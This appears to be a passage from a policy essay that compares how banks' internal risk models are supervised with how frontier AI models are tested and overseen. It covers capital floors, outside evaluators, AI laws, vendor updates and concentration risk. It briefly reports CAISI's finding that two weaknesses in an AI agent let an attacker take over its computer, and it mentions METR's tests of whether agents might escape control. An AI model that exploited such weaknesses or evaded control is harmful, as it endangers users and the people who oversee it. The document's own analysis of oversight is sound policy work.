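Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Optimistic estimates could accumulate unintentionally, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm may offer it the best terms and win the loan. But the banks charged more interest on loans in the approved portfolios than on other loans, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The interest figures cover only a small part of the sample.

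Supervisors had little chance of seeing the pattern because they did not have the interest rates and assessed models one at a time. Suppose a model predicts a default rate of 0.38%, the median estimate, and the true rate is 0.54%. Among 1,000 loans, a supervisor would expect about four defaults and see about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 100,000 loans pooled from many banks, the supervisor would expect 380 and see 540. Lowering the estimates for existing loans once a portfolio gained approval would have been easy to spot, but the banks did not do this. The bias was worse for loans they made after the reform.

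A US study, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), points the same way. It compared 15 banks' estimates for the same borrowers between 2010 and 2013, using syndicated loans, which several banks share. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default probability, by as much as one percentage point. That is enough to raise the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%. The study didn't compare the estimates with later defaults, so it can't show whose were right. A bank might also hold little capital and give low estimates because it is sincerely optimistic. However, the pattern remained when the economists allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

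Plosser and Santos also noted that banks faced no specified penalty when these models performed poorly. The Basel multiplier does impose one for VaR models.

In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that included more than 200 on-site examinations. In 2021 it reported that the resulting corrections had raised risk-weighted amounts for those models by about 12%, or €275 billion. This suggests that close supervision of models banks build themselves can work, but it takes a large staff and the ability to compare many banks at once.

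### Capital floors and the case for internal models

Regulators also limited how much capital a model could save. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms include an output floor:

risk-weighted amount = the larger of the models' total and 72.5% of the standard total

Regulators set the weights used to calculate the standard total. If that total is €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion, the floor raises the result to €72.5 billion. At a minimum ratio of 8%, the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.4 billion.

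The floor works without anyone having to prove that a model is wrong, but it is crude. If the models give €80 billion when the right answer is €95 billion, the floor does nothing. And a bank already held at the floor saves no capital by making its models more accurate. The same reforms set a minimum default estimate of 0.05% for companies. This would hardly have changed the estimates for the safest-looking German loans, which averaged 0.06% even though 0.53% of those loans defaulted.

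The floor's future differs by country. The UK will phase it in between 2027 and 2030, according to KPMG. US regulators fought hard for the floor but have since abandoned it, as Risk.net reported in *US blows the floors off Basel III*. Their March 2026 proposal would remove most internal models for credit and operational risk. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that this is no precedent for weakening the EU's floor. That seems right, because a bank that can't use its own credit models has much less need for a limit on them. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its capital rules.

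Internal models have a good defence. Under the older rules, a bank held the same capital against loans to safe and risky companies, which made the risky loans, with their higher interest rates, more attractive. The approved German models were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default, even though their estimates were too low overall. Banks that adopted the approach also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform did more harm than good.

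Banks can also disagree honestly. Federal Reserve economists found in 2013 that, for the same loans, the bank with the highest estimates of loss after a default would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. But some banks may be better at recovering their money, and banks with lower estimates tended to take larger shares of the loans, which suggests that they believed their estimates. Differences in the estimated probability of default are harder to defend, because that probability shouldn't depend on who made the loan.

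For frontier models, the equivalent of a floor would be a minimum set of safeguards that developers must keep whatever their tests show. A developer whose tests suggest that a model gives little help with pathogens could relax its filters, but only down to that minimum. An outside body could also have several developers grade the same conversations. If one developer regularly found fewer faults in its own model's answers than the others did, the body could investigate that developer first. Developers have a reason to grade their rivals harshly, so the conversations should include some whose faults the body already knows, to check the grades against.

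### Who tests frontier models from outside

Several outside groups already test frontier models, but most depend on the developer's consent.

| Outside group | What it may see | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK government testing bodies | Unreleased models, under voluntary agreements | None under those agreements |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | Whatever the developer agrees to share | None |
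| Public benchmarks, such as Gray Swan's | Models available to customers | None |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, and the model itself through an API or its source code | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is the AI Security Institute. They have found serious faults. In 2025, CAISI discovered two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

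METR is a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and whether they might escape control. For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read some of the model's written reasoning and answered questions about the model's development. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. A bank can't veto its examiner's findings in this way. Developers have a fair interest in protecting trade secrets, so a better arrangement would let them remove specific secrets, with the evaluator stating publicly that material was removed and whether the removals affect the conclusion.

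Some proposals would turn such tests into regular audits. In January 2026 AVERI, an institute founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest involves a short audit with limited access, and the highest would provide evidence strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. If the level were stated, customers could tell whether "independently tested" means a week with the public product or months with the training records.

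Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2023 paper that frontier developers need internal audit too. The auditors would be independent of senior management and report to the board. They could find weak risk practices, give directors more accurate information and act as a contact for whistleblowers. This may be the easiest bank practice to copy, because it requires no new law and developers wouldn't have to share secrets outside the company. It would be especially useful where the developer's own reviewers only advise the chief executive, since it would give the board another source of information.

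### What the law requires

The EU goes furthest in providing for outside review. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's voluntary code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the riskiest models. Developers can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

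California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require outside testing. New York's amended RAISE Act sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. The office's staff will at least have colleagues who know how to examine a firm's internal controls.

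There is no comparable federal law. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would let evaluators work without a licence. Requiring a licence could keep out evaluators who lack competence or depend on the developer for income, but it could also shrink a field that has few qualified people. A reasonable compromise would be to let anyone test, but to require evaluators to meet published standards of skill and independence for their tests to count as an outside check required by law.

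The draft's more serious limit is that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. When an EU bank wants to make a material change to a capital model, the bank bears the burden of proof and delay works against it. The draft would put the government in that position, and it might still be gathering evidence when the developer released its next version. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

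International commitments are looser still. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate.

### When a supplier updates a bank's model

Most banks that use frontier models buy them. Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for a bank to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results, even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. The bank should also justify and evaluate any changes it makes to suit its own business. Strictly, this guidance covers a vendor's credit-scoring model but not a vendor's chatbot. For chatbots, the OCC's November framework has a component on vendors, and the OCC suggests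 that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation.

The bank can first protect itself by controlling when it changes models. Developers often let business customers keep using a fixed version after a newer one appears. Other parts of the system can still change, as Claude's serving faults in 2025 showed, so the bank still needs the tests for hidden changes described earlier.

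Developers also retire fixed versions. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. JPMorgan's hurried review of one VaR model took about that long, and a bank with 40 uses of a frontier model would have to test them all in that time. The bank should therefore rank its uses in advance and start testing when the new version appears, instead of waiting for the retirement notice.

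The bank is well placed to write these tests because it knows how it uses the model far better than the supplier does. Suppose it uses a model to sort customer complaints and keeps 600 old ones with agreed answers. The old version gets 18 wrong. The new version corrects 15 of these but makes nine new mistakes, so it gets 12 wrong. If seven of the new mistakes are fraud reports sent to the wrong team, the bank should not switch until it has fixed them, perhaps by changing its own prompt, even though the new version makes fewer mistakes overall. The bank should run the tests with its real prompts and tools, and keep the test cases out of the supplier's training data.

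The contract can supply some of what the bank cannot see for itself.

| Contract term | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes to filters, system prompts and serving code as well as weights | A version name may not reveal them |
| A period in which both versions run | The bank can compare them and switch back |
| A summary of the supplier's tests and known weaknesses | The bank can aim its own tests at likely faults |
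| Prompt notice of incidents | Another customer may find a fault first |
| A right to audit, or to see an independent auditor's report | The supplier's summary may be too favourable |

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. A small bank outside the EU may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it could share tests and their costs with other small banks.

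Compensation is a poor substitute for these terms. American Banker's commentary says that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, and that insurers may now exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a bank pays $2 million a year for a model and a faulty update costs it $30 million, it would recover at most $2 million from the supplier under that cap. Banks should therefore limit what the model can do without a person's approval, and keep another way to do the work.

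### When many institutions depend on the same update

A bank that tests an update carefully can still be exposed to the update's effects on others. Suppose 100 banks each face a 1% chance of a harmful update every month. If they use unrelated models, about one bank a month has a problem, and the chance that ten or more have one in the same month is below one in 10 million. If they all use the same model and update together, no bank has a problem in 99 months out of 100, and all 100 have one in the remaining month. The average number of problems is the same, but over ten years there is a 70% chance that every bank is hit in the same month at least once. Customers couldn't then move to an unaffected competitor, and the banks would all be calling the same supplier.

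In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) develop this argument mathematically. They treat a bad update to a shared model as a common shock, whose effect does not shrink as more agents or institutions are added. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any one model beforehand, because monitoring cannot stop an irreversible action. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. To reach the conclusion about monitoring, they also assume that review cannot intercept such an action. This holds for a trade that executes in a millisecond, but a bank can often hold a large payment for an hour.

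Banks could add a second supplier, but that is expensive, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Staggering the switch costs less. If a supplier with 100 bank customers updates five first and waits two weeks, the other 95 can avoid any fault found in that time. Each bank would rather let others go first, so the supplier or a supervisor has to set the order. A common retirement date for the old version makes staggering less effective because it forces all the remaining customers to switch at the same time.

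No single bank can see how many others rely on the same model version. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's internal reports under the OCC's framework may include concentrations, which would show how much of the bank's own work depends on one supplier. Supervisors could collect these reports and combine them. They would need to record the underlying model as well as the vendor, because a bank's fraud detector, chatbot and legal research tool may come from three vendors but run on the same weights.
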